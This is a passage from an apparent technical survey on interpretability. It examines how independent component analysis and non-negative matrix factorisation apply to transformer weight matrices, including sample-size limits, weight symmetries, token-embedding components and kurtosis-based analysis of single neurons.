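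These conditions are easier to meet than those for a unique NMF, which depend on where the factors have zeros. But the theorem assumes that the full distribution of the data is known, which would require unlimited samples. It also covers sources that FastICA misses. Ricci and colleagues built a source with a skewed distribution and no fourth-order signal. FastICA failed to find it because its standard contrast functions treat positive and negative values alike.

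A good fit is no evidence that the conditions hold, because ICA reproduces any matrix exactly when it has as many components as dimensions. Similarly, semi-NMF can fit almost any matrix with one more factor than SVD needs.

### Neurons and tokens as samples

A researcher can apply ICA to the MLP input weights of one GPT-2 Small layer by treating each neuron as a sample. X is then the transposed weight matrix, with 768 rows for the coordinates of the residual stream and 3,072 columns for the neurons. Each column of A is a direction in the residual stream, and the matching row of S gives each neuron's coefficient on that direction. Together they make one weight factor. Centring removes the neurons' average input weight vector, which has to be added back as an extra factor with the same coefficient for every neuron.

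Independence usually describes a process that could keep producing samples. For example, a longer recording gives more moments of speech, and Liu and Han could have run GPT-2 on more text. But the layer has a fixed set of 3,072 neurons, so independence here can only mean that knowing a randomly chosen neuron's strength on one component gives no information about its strength on the others.

Exact independence of this kind is almost impossible because every combination of values would have to appear somewhere in the list, as with Donoho and Stodden's limb positions. Even if each component took only two values, 3,072 neurons would allow at most 11 components. ICA on weights can therefore find components that are at best roughly independent, and it will return a full set of non-Gaussian directions even if they are far from independent.

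This also differs from independence in text. Two directions may be unrelated across the neurons of a layer and still occur together in every sentence. Each neuron counts once, whether it fires on most tokens or none. Likewise, in the embedding matrix, "the" counts as much as a token that rarely appears.

The other choice is to treat the 768 stream coordinates as samples and the 3,072 neurons as variables. ICA then fails because there are fewer samples than variables. After centring, the 768 samples span at most 767 dimensions, and whitening places them at equal distances from one another. Nearly every matrix of this shape gives the same whitened data up to a rotation, so the sources ICA finds contain no information about the weights. To use ICA this way, the researcher would first have to reduce the data to far fewer dimensions.

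### Spurious components from too few samples

Särelä and Vigário (2003) warned in *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA* that when samples are few or noise is strong, ICA can produce components that are near zero except for a single spike. They demonstrated this on artificial signals and on recordings of the brain's magnetic field.

The cause is easy to see in pure Gaussian noise, which has no sources to find. After whitening, each sample in d dimensions has a length of about √d, or 28 for d = 768. If w points at one sample, the output for that sample is about 28, while most other outputs stay between −2 and 2. The fourth power of the large output is about d², so averaging over n samples adds about d²/n to the kurtosis, or 192 for n = 3,072. The other outputs shrink slightly, so each sample has a direction with an excess kurtosis of about 190, compared with 3 for a real Laplace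 source.

| Data from GPT-2 Small | Samples | Dimensions | Samples per dimension | Excess kurtosis obtainable from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP input weights, one layer | 3,072 neurons | 768 | 4 | about 190 |
| OV matrix, one head, reduced to its rank | 768 stream coordinates | 64 | 12 | about 5 |
| Token embeddings | 50,257 tokens | 768 | 65 | about 12 |
| Activations used by Liu and Han, one layer | 1,000,000 token positions | 768 | 1,302 | about 0.6 |

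The log cosh contrast is less sensitive to extreme values than kurtosis, but it has the same problem with four samples per dimension. Its average (for a = 1) is about 0.37 for a Gaussian and 0.34 for a Laplace source, and lower for heavier tails. The direction through a single neuron scores 0.30, which is further from the Gaussian value than the real source, so log cosh still favours it. With 65 samples per dimension, that direction scores 0.37, and log cosh favours the Laplace source. Kurtosis would favour the single-neuron direction in both cases, so the choice of contrast function matters for embeddings.

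A spurious component can be hard to recognise when ICA is run on weights. When w points at one neuron, the matching column of A is exactly that neuron's input vector, minus the layer average and rescaled, so ICA has only returned an existing neuron. If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main function, the component may well look meaningful, and a researcher could credit ICA with finding it. It helps to check how many neurons use the component strongly, and to run the same procedure on Gaussian noise with the same shape and covariance as the weights.

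PCA can reduce the number of dimensions before ICA. Reducing the MLP input weights to 50 dimensions gives 61 neurons per dimension, and noise can then reach an excess kurtosis of only about 0.7. But PCA keeps the directions with the most variance across neurons, so it may discard a direction that only a few neurons read.

FastICA may also miss real sources. Ricci and colleagues studied how many samples it takes to find a single non-Gaussian direction in generated data. With unlimited computing, the number grows in proportion to the dimension d, and for efficient algorithms it grows as d². They proved that FastICA from a random start needs about d⁴. For d = 768, d² is about 590,000 and d⁴ is about 350 billion. The constants in these growth rates are unknown, so they don't give a threshold for any particular matrix, but every 768-dimensional weight matrix in the table has far fewer than d²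 samples.

FastICA can need far fewer samples on real data than the theory suggests. Ricci and colleagues found that on small patches of photographs it made no progress with 2d samples but succeeded with 2d². They attributed this success partly to how strongly non-Gaussian photographs are. Trained weights might have equally non-Gaussian directions, but the MLP input weights provide only 4d samples, which is much closer to the 2d that failed.

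ICA did poorly in one direct test on weights. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) tried to split single neurons of Gemma-2-2B-it into separate concepts. As a baseline for their own kurtosis-based method, they ran FastICA on the token embeddings most similar and most opposed to a neuron's weight vector. Given an example that activated the neuron, an automated judge picked the right component's description out of five 18% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The test covered 40 neurons, and it can't separate the effect of having few samples from the effect of choosing them by their similarity to one vector.

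### Superposition and correlated features

ICA's assumptions may not hold for a language model, even with unlimited samples. Barez and colleagues question its use on activations because there may be more features than dimensions and the features may depend on one another. Both concerns also apply to weights.

If three independent sources in two dimensions have equal excess kurtosis k and directions at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, the output along a direction at angle t mixes them with weights cos t, cos(t − 60°) and cos(t − 120°). For any t, the squares of these weights add up to 3/2 and their fourth powers to 9/8, so the excess kurtosis is k(9/8)/(3/2)² = k/2 in every direction. Kurtosis therefore cannot be used to distinguish the true directions from any others. If k is large, as it is for features that are rarely present, every direction has a high kurtosis, so a high value does not show that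 a component matches a feature.

Superposition is less of a problem for ICA in high dimensions, where many directions can fit with only slight overlap. Suppose 1,536 equally strong sources, each with excess kurtosis k, are spread evenly over 768 dimensions. A direction that matches one source then has an excess kurtosis of about k/4, compared with about k/500 for a typical random direction. The sources still stand out enough that FastICA could find some of them given enough samples. But it can return at most 768 directions, so it misses at least half the sources, and it must keep those directions orthogonal after whitening, which shifts its estimates of the others slightly.

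The same constraint affects correlated features. In whitened data, the correlation between two outputs equals the cosine of the angle between their directions. Two features with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore 60 degrees apart, but ICA's components have to be 90 degrees apart. In an embedding matrix, for example, the features "noun" and "plural" are likely to be correlated, because plural nouns are all nouns. If one component matches "noun" exactly, the best remaining component for "plural" has part of "noun" subtracted from it. At a correlation of 0.5, that component would still have a correlation of 0.87 with the real "plural" feature, so a reader might label it correctly. But using the "noun" component to edit the model would also change how plural a token is. A variant called independent subspace analysis requires independence only between groups of components, not within them, but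 the researcher has to choose the groups' sizes.

The limit on Gaussian sources also matters for weights, because training usually starts from random Gaussian values. Where training has changed the weights little, they may still be close to Gaussian, and ICA will return arbitrary mixtures.

Overcomplete ICA drops the limit on the number of sources. In theory the data still determine the columns of A, provided that the sources are independent, none is Gaussian and no two columns are parallel. But A is no longer square, so whitening can't reduce the problem to a rotation, and standard FastICA doesn't apply. Knowing A is no longer enough to recover S either, because many combinations of sources give the same data. The usual remedy is to pick the most probable combination under an assumed distribution. For Laplace sources, this is the combination with the smallest sum of absolute values. Training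 an SAE with a penalty on the size of its feature strengths has a similar objective.

Overcomplete ICA still assumes independence, and it makes the shortage of samples worse. For the MLP input weights, 1,536 directions of length 768 already contain half as many numbers as the matrix. With 3,072 directions, each neuron can have its own source. This fits the matrix perfectly and is as sparse as possible, but the directions just repeat the neurons' input weights.

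## How the choice of matrix and coordinates changes the factors

NMF and ICA both factorise a weight matrix, but many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function. A factor found in one set may therefore be absent from another, in which case it reflects the particular weights that training produced rather than the function they compute.

*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) demonstrates this problem for gradients, which measure how strongly a model's error responds to small changes in its weights. Engineers sometimes shrink a model by removing the attention heads with the smallest gradients. Kim multiplied each head's query weights by a number and divided its key weights by the same number. The predictions stayed the same, but the ranking of heads by gradient size changed. In one transformer that classifies film reviews, the two rankings disagreed on four of the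 22 heads to remove, and the two smaller models classified 50.92% and 94.84% of the reviews correctly.

Kim chose the numbers deliberately. The eight public models in the study were already close to balanced, since factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to make the paired weights equal in size. The study didn't use NMF or ICA, but both methods operate on the stored weights and can fail in the same way.

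### Changes that leave the model's behaviour the same

For any invertible matrix M, the pair W_O M and M⁻¹W_V gives the same attention head as W_O and W_V, but can divide it into different parts. For example, suppose a two-dimensional head copies both coordinates, with one part copying the first and the other copying the second. After applying M = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], the first part reads the first coordinate minus the second and writes the result to the first, while the second part reads the second coordinate and writes it to both. Dar and colleagues split a head into 64 terms that are arbitrary in the same way.

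M can even affect how regular the matrices' entries are. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) gives an example in which one pair of matrices contains six distinct values and another pair with the same product contains only two.

A similar change works for W_Q and W_K. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) proves that the only other change that works for a standard attention layer is reordering its heads. The OV and QK matrices therefore keep everything about a head that its function determines, so it makes more sense to factor them than the four matrices they come from. Many newer models rotate their queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, which allows fewer changes to W_Q and W_K.

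MLP neurons allow fewer changes. Reordering them never affects the MLP's output, as long as each neuron keeps its own input and output weights. Whether they can be rescaled depends on the nonlinear function σ. With ReLU, multiplying a neuron's input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c, so dividing its output weights by c cancels the change. GELU, the smooth function that GPT-2 uses, doesn't have this property. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) lists reordering as the only exact change GELU allows. In a gated MLP, multiplying a neuron's "up" row by any non-zero number and dividing its "down" column by the same number leaves the output unchanged.

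Rotating the residual stream by an orthogonal matrix Q means changing every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. Most of the model is linear at these points, so the only obstacle is normalisation. Llama 3 and many other models use RMSNorm, which divides the stream vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. A rotation doesn't affect the division, because it preserves the vector's size, but the gains are a problem because they treat each coordinate differently. *QuaRot* (2024) first multiplies the gains into the neighbouring weight matrices, after which any rotation leaves the model's outputs unchanged. It rotates models to make them easier to compress, so two copies of the same model can already have different weights.

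Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proved that if the gains stay separate, one can only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs, unless some coordinates share the same gains in every layer. No two coordinates had the same gains in every layer in the five public models that Sweeney checked.

LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. This singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, so one can reorder the coordinates but can't flip the signs of only some of them. When Sweeney flipped only some signs in GPT-2, the token scores changed by as much as 105.8, compared with at most 0.00013 for permitted changes in seven other models. But the restriction comes from how the model is written down. Theus and colleagues show that LayerNorm equals centring followed by RMSNorm, with gains and offsets.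 Once the centring and gains are moved into neighbouring matrices, GPT-2 allows any rotation too.

### What each method tolerates

Reordering the rows or columns of a matrix only reorders the entries of its NMF factors. Multiplying the rows by positive numbers also keeps an exact NMF exact, but an approximate NMF will fit the enlarged rows more closely.

Rotation can change the answer completely. The earlier matrix W = [[1, 1], [1, −1]] computes the sum and difference of its inputs, and its negative entry rules out NMF. Now rotate the inputs (with a reflection) to new coordinates:

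x₁′ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and x₂′ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

The same function is now √2 times the identity matrix, which has no negative entries and only one exact NMF with two factors, each connecting one input to one output. Whether the function has non-negative parts therefore depends on the coordinates. In an RMSNorm model, even flipping the sign of one coordinate swaps the positive and negative parts of a column of W_in, so the result of factoring the two parts separately depends on an arbitrary choice of sign.

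ICA tolerates much more. Let x be a centred sample with covariance C, and replace it with Tx, where T is any invertible matrix. The original whitened sample is z = C^(−1/2)x. The new covariance is TCTᵀ, so the new whitened sample is

z′ = (TCTᵀ)^(−1/2) T x = Rz, where R = (TCTᵀ)^(−1/2) T C^(1/2)

Multiplying out RRᵀ gives the identity matrix, so R is orthogonal. ICA already searches over all rotations, so the candidate outputs and their scores don't change. The sources S stay the same, and the mixing matrix A becomes TA.

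For MLP input weights with neurons as the samples, this means rotating the stream doesn't change any neuron's coefficients. Folding in the gains doesn't change them either, provided none is zero. If PCA is used to reduce the dimensions first, rotation still has no effect, but folding in the gains can change the coefficients, because PCA keeps the directions with the most variance and the gains can change which directions those are.

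The protection covers only the mixed coordinates, so rescaling along the axis that supplies the samples can still change the result. If the neurons' coefficients in a gated MLP follow a Gaussian distribution along every direction, multiplying half of the "up" rows by 3 and dividing the matching "down" columns by 3 leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but raises the excess kurtosis from zero to 1.92 in every direction. The weights then look heavy-tailed. A researcher can avoid this by first scaling every neuron so that its "down" column has length one. Kim used a similar remedy for gradients, rescaling each pair of matrices to a standard balance before measuring them.

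OV matrices have a more serious problem because both of their axes are residual stream coordinates. Rotating the stream turns W_OV into QW_OVQᵀ. If the columns are the samples, the Q on the left doesn't affect ICA, but the Qᵀ on the right replaces every sample with a mixture of all 768. When Q is a random rotation, the whitened data follow the same distribution for every head, so the sources ICA finds contain no information about the head. A source from the original matrix, however heavy its tails, has an expected excess kurtosis of about −0.008 after the rotation. Transposing the matrix doesn't help, and QK matrices have the same problem.

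| Matrix, and samples for ICA | Arbitrary choices | ICA components | NMF factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings; tokens | Rotation of the stream | Same | Change |
| GPT-2's MLP input weights; neurons | Rotation of the stream, order of neurons | Same | Change |
| "Up" weights of a gated MLP; neurons | Rotation of the stream, order, scale and sign of neurons | Nearly the same if the neurons have a standard scale | Change |
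| OV or QK matrix; stream coordinates | Rotation of the stream | Change | Change |

Measurements on real models also show that rotation removes heavy tails. In *SpinQuant* (2024), a random rotation brought the kurtosis of activations close to the Gaussian value in every layer. *How Much Does Random Rotation Help GPTQ?* (2026) notes that real weights are not Gaussian and that random rotations tend to make them more Gaussian. These results also mean that a trained model's coordinates are not random. Some have unusually large values, perhaps because common training algorithms adjust each coordinate separately. ICA on a stored OV matrix might find a real pattern, but the pattern would disappear in a rotated copy that behaves identically.

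### Proposals for OV matrices

*B08 — ICA / NMF*, a page in an online framework for interpretability methods, proposes running ICA on OV matrices to see whether the components match operations such as copying and suppressing tokens. It also proposes running NMF on the absolute values of the matrices. The page describes both as theoretical, and the framework has no script for them.

As proposed, the ICA analysis would depend on an arbitrary basis. NMF on absolute values would depend on it somewhat less, because absolute values don't change when a coordinate's sign flips. If an RMSNorm model's gains stay separate, the NMF factors would change only in the order of their entries. But a rotation would still change the factors, and absolute values discard the signs that determine what the matrix computes. For instance, if one head copies 64 coordinates and another suppresses the same 64, one OV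 matrix has 1s where the other has −1s. Their absolute values are identical, so NMF could not separate the two operations, which the ICA proposal is meant to distinguish.

Under the page's rules for interpreting results, a close fit with few NMF factors counts as a sign of a clean circuit. But the absolute values of the earlier 64 × 64 matrix of 1s and −1s would pass this test with a single factor, because they are all 1. A failure to improve on SVD counts as evidence that orthogonal parts are sufficient, but ICA and NMF could also fail on a raw OV matrix because the stream coordinates are wrong.

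### Expanding a head into token space

Tokens offer a way out, because a token keeps its identity however the model stores its vector. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, describe each head by the matrix

M = E W_OV U

where E is the embedding matrix and U the unembedding matrix. They write vectors as rows, so W_OV here is the transpose of the matrix used above. The entry in row s and column t estimates how much the head raises the score of token t when it attends to token s. Rotating the stream replaces the three matrices with EQ, QᵀW_OVQ and QᵀU, and every Q cancels in the product.

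Elhelo and Geva looked for known relations in the rows of M, such as countries and their capitals, instead of factoring it. They counted how often the right answer was among the highest-scoring tokens. In Llama-3.1 8B, this count correlated with the heads' outputs at 0.85 for country–capital pairs, but at only 0.44 for works and their locations. Ablation gave stronger evidence. Removing the heads that scored highest for capitals reduced Pythia 12B's accuracy on capitals from 97% to zero, while removing random heads left it at 95%. Accuracy on control tasks barely changed.

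These tests show that M can capture real functions of a head. One reason to split M into parts is that 38% of the GPT-2 XL heads with an identified relation handled relations from more than one category, such as translation and general knowledge.

GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, and for each one M has 50,257 × 50,257 entries (about 2.5 billion), which take up about 10 gigabytes at four bytes each. But the rank of M is at most 64, because M is the product of EW_Vᵀ (50,257 × 64) and W_OᵀU (64 × 50,257).

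ICA needs only the thin tables. With the input tokens as samples, it has 785 samples per dimension, compared with 12 in the raw OV matrix. Because invertible changes don't affect the sources ICA finds, these depend only on EW_Vᵀ, and two heads that read tokens in the same way but write different things get the same sources. The heads differ only in the output side of each weight factor. With the output tokens as samples, the sources depend only on what the head writes, not on what it reads.

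NMF gains less from the expansion. M has negative entries wherever the head lowers a token's score, and taking absolute values or clipping usually destroys the low rank, so the software has to process all 2.5 billion entries. The signs are also partly arbitrary, because adding a constant to any row of M shifts every token's score equally and leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. This freedom does not affect ICA, and subtracting each row's average removes it.

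Expansion also favours functions that single tokens can express. Elhelo and Geva expect M to miss idioms and positional features. When they asked GPT-4o to describe the strongest mappings of heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, it found a pattern in 60–96% of heads in the middle and upper layers but only 20–60% in the early and last layers. People who checked a sample agreed with GPT-4o 80% of the time on whether there was a pattern. Heads in early layers may write features that later layers use but that don't promote a particular token, while heads in later layers receive vectors that no longer resemble token embeddings.

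The length of each token's embedding vector also affects the factors. Elhelo and Geva point out that the largest entries of M can simply belong to tokens with long embedding vectors. They therefore ranked tokens by how much the head lengthens or shortens their vectors, and in GPT-2 XL the resulting lists had almost nothing in common with lists of the largest entries. A factorisation that minimises squared error would mainly fit the tokens with long vectors, so it may be better to scale the rows first.

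### Evidence that neuron axes are meaningful

MLP neurons may not need this kind of expansion, because the nonlinearity fixes their axes. This does not show that each axis has a meaning of its own.

Activations are distributed differently along the neuron axes than along random directions in the same space. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) measured the neuron activation vectors that enter the "down" matrix in five models. Their excess kurtosis was between 222 and 1,138, and a full rotation brought it close to zero. A few neurons therefore account for most of the activity at any one time. However, a neuron could be strongly active only rarely and still respond to several unrelated things.

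Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He argues that many neurons look polysemantic only because they started with a single function and extended it during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The audit was preliminary, and he acknowledges that the percentages depend on how weak an activation he counts and what he considers a single function.

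Shone and Dunlap provide more direct evidence because they intervened on the model, switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once, and that its output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of them represented concepts related to the fact. In their follow-up on safety uses, they steered models with single neurons about as well as with trained methods, but neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

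Tigges and colleagues tested whether written descriptions of neurons predict their behaviour. A model given the descriptions distinguished passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The study focused on strong activations, where neurons have most of their effect. Some neurons remained polysemantic.

An explanation in terms of clear neurons can still be long. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 of them per token, by inneratom-ai's count. In two other models, which send each token to a few specialised "expert" MLPs, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from this sorting of tokens. Grouping the tokens with k-means instead made the neurons look almost as selective.

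This evidence supports using neurons as the samples for ICA much more strongly than using stream coordinates. A factor would add most to what single neurons show if it grouped neurons that work together, such as the many neurons involved in recalling one fact.

Shone and Dunlap's result on layers also suggests a way to collect more samples. If neurons write in roughly the same directions throughout the network, a researcher could run ICA on the output weights of all layers together. In GPT-2 Small that would give 36,864 neurons, or 48 per dimension instead of 4. The excess kurtosis that ICA could obtain from noise would fall from about 190 to about 16, still well above the 3 of a Laplace source.

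## Independent components of token-embedding matrices

A token-embedding matrix is the transformer weight matrix best suited to ICA, because it has many samples, one per token, and its components don't depend on how the residual stream is rotated. Researchers had already run ICA on word vectors from simpler networks, and in June 2026 Liu and Han ran it on the embedding matrices of three transformers.

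### Earlier work on word vectors

Before transformers, researchers trained small networks to predict which words appear near one another, and kept the single fixed vector learned for each word. Musil and Mareček (2022), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, trained 512-dimensional vectors this way, mostly on news text, and ran FastICA on them with 512 components. In about 360 components, a small group of words had extreme scores on one side while the rest of the vocabulary stayed near zero. They suspected that the remaining components were mostly noise. When they repeated ICA from a different random start, a large share of the components each matched only one component from the first run.

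Musil and Mareček tested whether the components had a meaning by showing judges the four most extreme words on one side of a component, together with an "intruder" taken from another component. If the four words belong together, the intruder should stand out. People found it 42% of the time for ICA components and 31% of the time for the original coordinates of the vectors, against 20% for guessing. The language model GPT-3.5 found it 46% of the time for ICA and 27% for PCA. Musil and Mareček expected a maximum of about 50%, because the test covered both sides of every component and usually only one side has a meaning.

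The components also depended on the training text. One component of the news vectors grouped the surnames of famous people called David. Vectors trained on Wikipedia had a component that ordered words by gender, whereas the component for people in the news vectors did not separate men from women.

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, looked for components that different languages share. They ran ICA separately on 300-dimensional vectors for 50,000 words in each of seven languages, then used translated word pairs to match the English components with the most similar ones in the other languages. Many matched closely, including components for first names, plants, and ships and the sea. PCA components matched much less well. The researchers found similar matches with BERT and with image models, but for these they used activations rather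 than weights.

In the same study, Yamagiwa and colleagues used the matched components to translate English words into five other languages. The translations were correct 19% of the time with ICA, about 1% with PCA, and 85% with a linear map trained on translated pairs. The languages therefore share some components, but far too few to translate well. When the researchers scrambled each language's vectors with random rotations and rescaling, ICA's accuracy barely changed, as expected from its tolerance of invertible changes, but the accuracy of a trained map that could only rotate the vectors fell from 85% to 19%.

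Yamagiwa and colleagues found that sampling words in proportion to their frequency gave better components than counting each word once. They judged the components by how well a few per word preserved word similarities and analogies. Liu and Han count each token once.

### Fitting the embedding matrices

Liu and Han factored the token-embedding matrices of GPT-2 Small (50,257 rows), Gemma 2 2B (256,000) and Qwen 3.5 2B (248,320). They used the same procedure for residual-stream activations. Standard FastICA often failed to converge on the activations, so they changed the algorithm in three ways.

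They first divide each row by its length, so that a few very long vectors can't dominate the fit. With a million activations per layer of GPT-2 Small, every component then converged in 8 of the 12 layers, up from 2. For embeddings, this also avoids the problem that Elhelo and Geva had with long token vectors. However, it discards any information in the lengths, and some invertible changes to the stream can now affect the ICA result. Rotating the stream still has no effect because it preserves lengths, but stretching some coordinates changes the lengths of different rows by different amounts.

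Liu and Han also relaxed the stopping rule. FastICA normally stops when every component's direction has almost stopped changing, so a single oscillating component can make a whole layer fail. They accepted a fit if at least 95% of the components had settled, and marked the others as unstable, so a fit with 768 components could have up to 38 unstable ones. This raised the number of accepted layers from 8 to 10.

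If a fit still fails, they halve the number of components and try again, down to a minimum of 16. Whitening then keeps fewer dimensions, and the components can't describe anything outside them. Gemma's embedding matrix evidently didn't need this step, because its components include number 2,034 and a halved fit would have had only 1,152.

Convergence is not evidence that the components are real. When Liu and Han normalised the rows, every component converged in 9 GPT-2 layers with only 1,000 activations, and in 8 with a million. A thousand samples in 768 dimensions is little more than one per dimension, which is few enough for ICA to produce spurious spikes.

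### King and queen

Liu and Han listed the five components with the largest absolute scores for each of several familiar words, to see how the components describe individual tokens. In Qwen 3.5 2B, "king" and "queen" share a component they labelled "Royal". "Queen" also scores highly on "Woman, Female" and "Letter Q". The other strong components of "king" include "Letter K", one for word structure and one for common tokens.

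This helps explain why "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen" but not exactly on it. A component's score is a linear function of the normalised embedding (plus a constant), so an exact analogy would require, for every component,

score(king) − score(man) + score(woman) = score(queen)

"King" can supply the royal part and "woman" the female part. But "Letter K" remains in the result, and none of the three words is likely to supply "Letter Q".

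The pairs are also not symmetrical in their components. "Queen" and "actress" both have "Woman, Female" among their top five components, but "king" and "actor" have no male component among theirs. "Father" does have one, "Men, Male", and "mother" has "Birth, Pregnancy" as well as the female component. A single male-to-female direction would hide these differences. However, a component outside the top five could still have a substantial score.

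Liu and Han chose these words because they are familiar examples, so the words don't show how often embeddings separate this neatly into components. The top five components for "bank" in Gemma 2 2B include "Bank" and "Money", but also "Hotel" and "Cook".

### The component audit

Liu and Han's audit gives a less selective picture because it drew 50 converged components at random from each model. Expert annotators tried to label the side of each component that had the strongest example. They read high-scoring examples, proposed a label and tested it on new sentences. One GPT-2 component, labelled "After", scored about −22 on "after" and about −1 when "when" replaced it. The annotators labelled 142 of the 150 components, 127 of them with high confidence. A second auditor then wrote new test sentences for those 127 labels and found 121 supported and 6 partly supported.

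Nearly all of this evidence concerns activations, because 145 of the 150 sampled components came from the residual stream. Only five came from embedding matrices, three from Gemma, two from Qwen and none from GPT-2. Annotators labelled four of these five with high confidence, as "kick", smiley emoji, "where" and "sort". Because the sample is so small, the true share of embedding components that annotators could label this confidently might be anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

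The fifth component remained unclear. Its excess kurtosis was only 0.2, so it may be an arbitrary mixture of Gaussian sources.

Three of the four labelled components group little more than different forms of one word, such as "where" and "Where". A search for the tokens with the most similar vectors would probably have found these groups too. Components such as "Royal" are more interesting because they connect different words, but none of the five did.

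Test sentences are also a weaker check on the labels of embedding components. In later layers, a component's score can depend on all the preceding text, so a new sentence can prove a label wrong. An embedding component gives "where" the same score in every sentence, so the auditor can only check which tokens score highly, and the matrix already contains that information.

Unlike the earlier studies of word vectors, which compared ICA with PCA, the audit had no control. Liu and Han's annotators didn't label PCA components or random directions in the same way, so it is hard to tell how much of the success is due to ICA and how much to skilled annotators who could keep revising a label until it worked.

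### What an embedding component shows about computation

Liu and Han compared ICA with other methods on two benchmark tests, but only for residual-stream activations, in two layers of each model. Sparse probing picks the few components that best separate one class of text, such as world news, and trains a classifier on their scores. ICA did about as well as public SAEs on this test and consistently better than PCA. Targeted perturbation sets the components linked to one class to zero and checks whether this affects the classifier for that class more than the others. ICA beat the SAEs when a small or moderate number of components were removed, but the SAEs became more competitive when more were removed. Both tests measure the output of trained classifiers, not the text the model generates.

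For embeddings, Liu and Han relied on inspection. Their later ICA Lens release for GPT-2 covers only the residual stream after each of the 12 layers, and the ICA Lens for Gemma 2 2B also has no embedding fit. The *Future projects* list in ICA Lens includes testing whether components can steer a model in practice.

An interpretable embedding component shows how the model's input vectors are arranged, but not whether any layer uses that arrangement. An attention head or MLP neuron may read a direction that combines "Royal" with many other components, or it may respond to "queen" as a single token, regardless of what it shares with "king". GPT-2 also uses the same matrix to score output tokens, so a component could exist mainly because it helps the model choose between next words.

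Ablation could help settle this. One could remove the "Royal" component from the embedding of "queen" and test whether the model still treats the word as royal. No published study appears to have ablated an independent component of a token-embedding matrix. The closest experiments edited embeddings along directions found by other methods.

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, built directions from pairs of opposites, such as "kind" and "cruel", in the embedding matrices of Gemma 3 models. They moved a word's vector along one direction by 35% of its length, restored its original length and asked the model which of two opposites it associated with the word. Moving "winter" toward "beautiful", for example, also made the model more likely to call it kind. These side effects grew with the cosine similarity between the two directions,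 averaging about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model.

Their results also suggest a drawback of whitening, ICA's first step. Before whitening, a word's position along these directions had a correlation of 0.3 to 0.7 with human ratings, depending on the scale. Whitening the embeddings lowered the correlation by about 20% on average. Kozlowski and colleagues argue that the overlap between directions carries part of the meaning, since people also tend to associate beauty with kindness. As with "noun" and "plural", ICA may therefore separate meanings that the model treats as related. Editing one component leaves every other ICA score unchanged, but it can have side effects because the model's layers don't use ICA scores.

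In the closest experiment to an ablation, described in *linear encoding of character level information in gpt j*, MW and JB trained a linear classifier for each letter of the alphabet to recognise which token embeddings of the language model GPT-J belong to words starting with that letter. Choosing whichever of the 26 resulting directions was closest to a token's embedding gave the right first letter for 98.7% of tokens, compared with 96.7% when GPT-J itself was asked. But when MW and JB removed the direction for the first letter from a token's embedding, GPT-J still named the right letter about 94.5% of the time. Reversing the embedding's position along that direction, instead of removing it, raised the error rate to 25%. Adding another letter's direction made GPT-J name that letter in about 94% of 300 trials, although its definitions of the words sometimes became less accurate.

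GPT-J's answers therefore depended on these directions, even though removing one had little effect. One likely reason is that, after removal, a token has zero similarity to its own letter's direction but often negative similarity to the other letters' directions, so the correct letter can still be the closest match.

Removing an ICA component could have the same problem. Scores on each component average zero across the vocabulary, so when a few tokens have very high scores, most of the others must be slightly below zero. If "Royal" has this shape, setting the score of "queen" to zero would still leave it a little more royal than a typical token. Lowering the score further would be a stronger test, but would need a comparison with equally large changes in random directions. MW and JB found that moving an embedding far enough in any direction made GPT-J give vague definitions, such as "a small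 round object", whatever the word.

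## Separating concepts within single MLP neurons by kurtosis

ICA on token embeddings has tens of thousands of samples, but an MLP layer of GPT-2 Small has only 3,072 neurons, or four per dimension. ROTATE, which Avrahamy and colleagues introduced in April 2026, avoids this shortage by analysing one neuron at a time, measuring kurtosis across the vocabulary instead of across neurons. Using only the weights, it looks for directions close to the neuron's weight vector that each affect only a few tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues call these directions vocabulary channels and propose that each one is a separate concept within the neuron.

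### Kurtosis across the vocabulary

Vocabulary projection multiplies a weight vector w by the unembedding matrix U to get one score per token, z = wU. If w is a neuron's output vector, these scores estimate how much the neuron directly raises or lowers each token's logit. The excess kurtosis of z is high when a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest are near zero.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) uses this measure to detect two kinds of neuron in GPT-2 Medium. Prediction neurons raise the logits of a small group of related tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, while suppression neurons lower the logits of such a group, such as tokens containing an open parenthesis. Both have high kurtosis, but their scores are skewed in opposite directions. In five copies of the model trained from different random seeds, prediction neurons became more common after the middle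 layers, but suppression neurons outnumbered them in the final layers. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) uses the same measure to choose readable neurons for case studies in OLMo-7B, all from the last layers.

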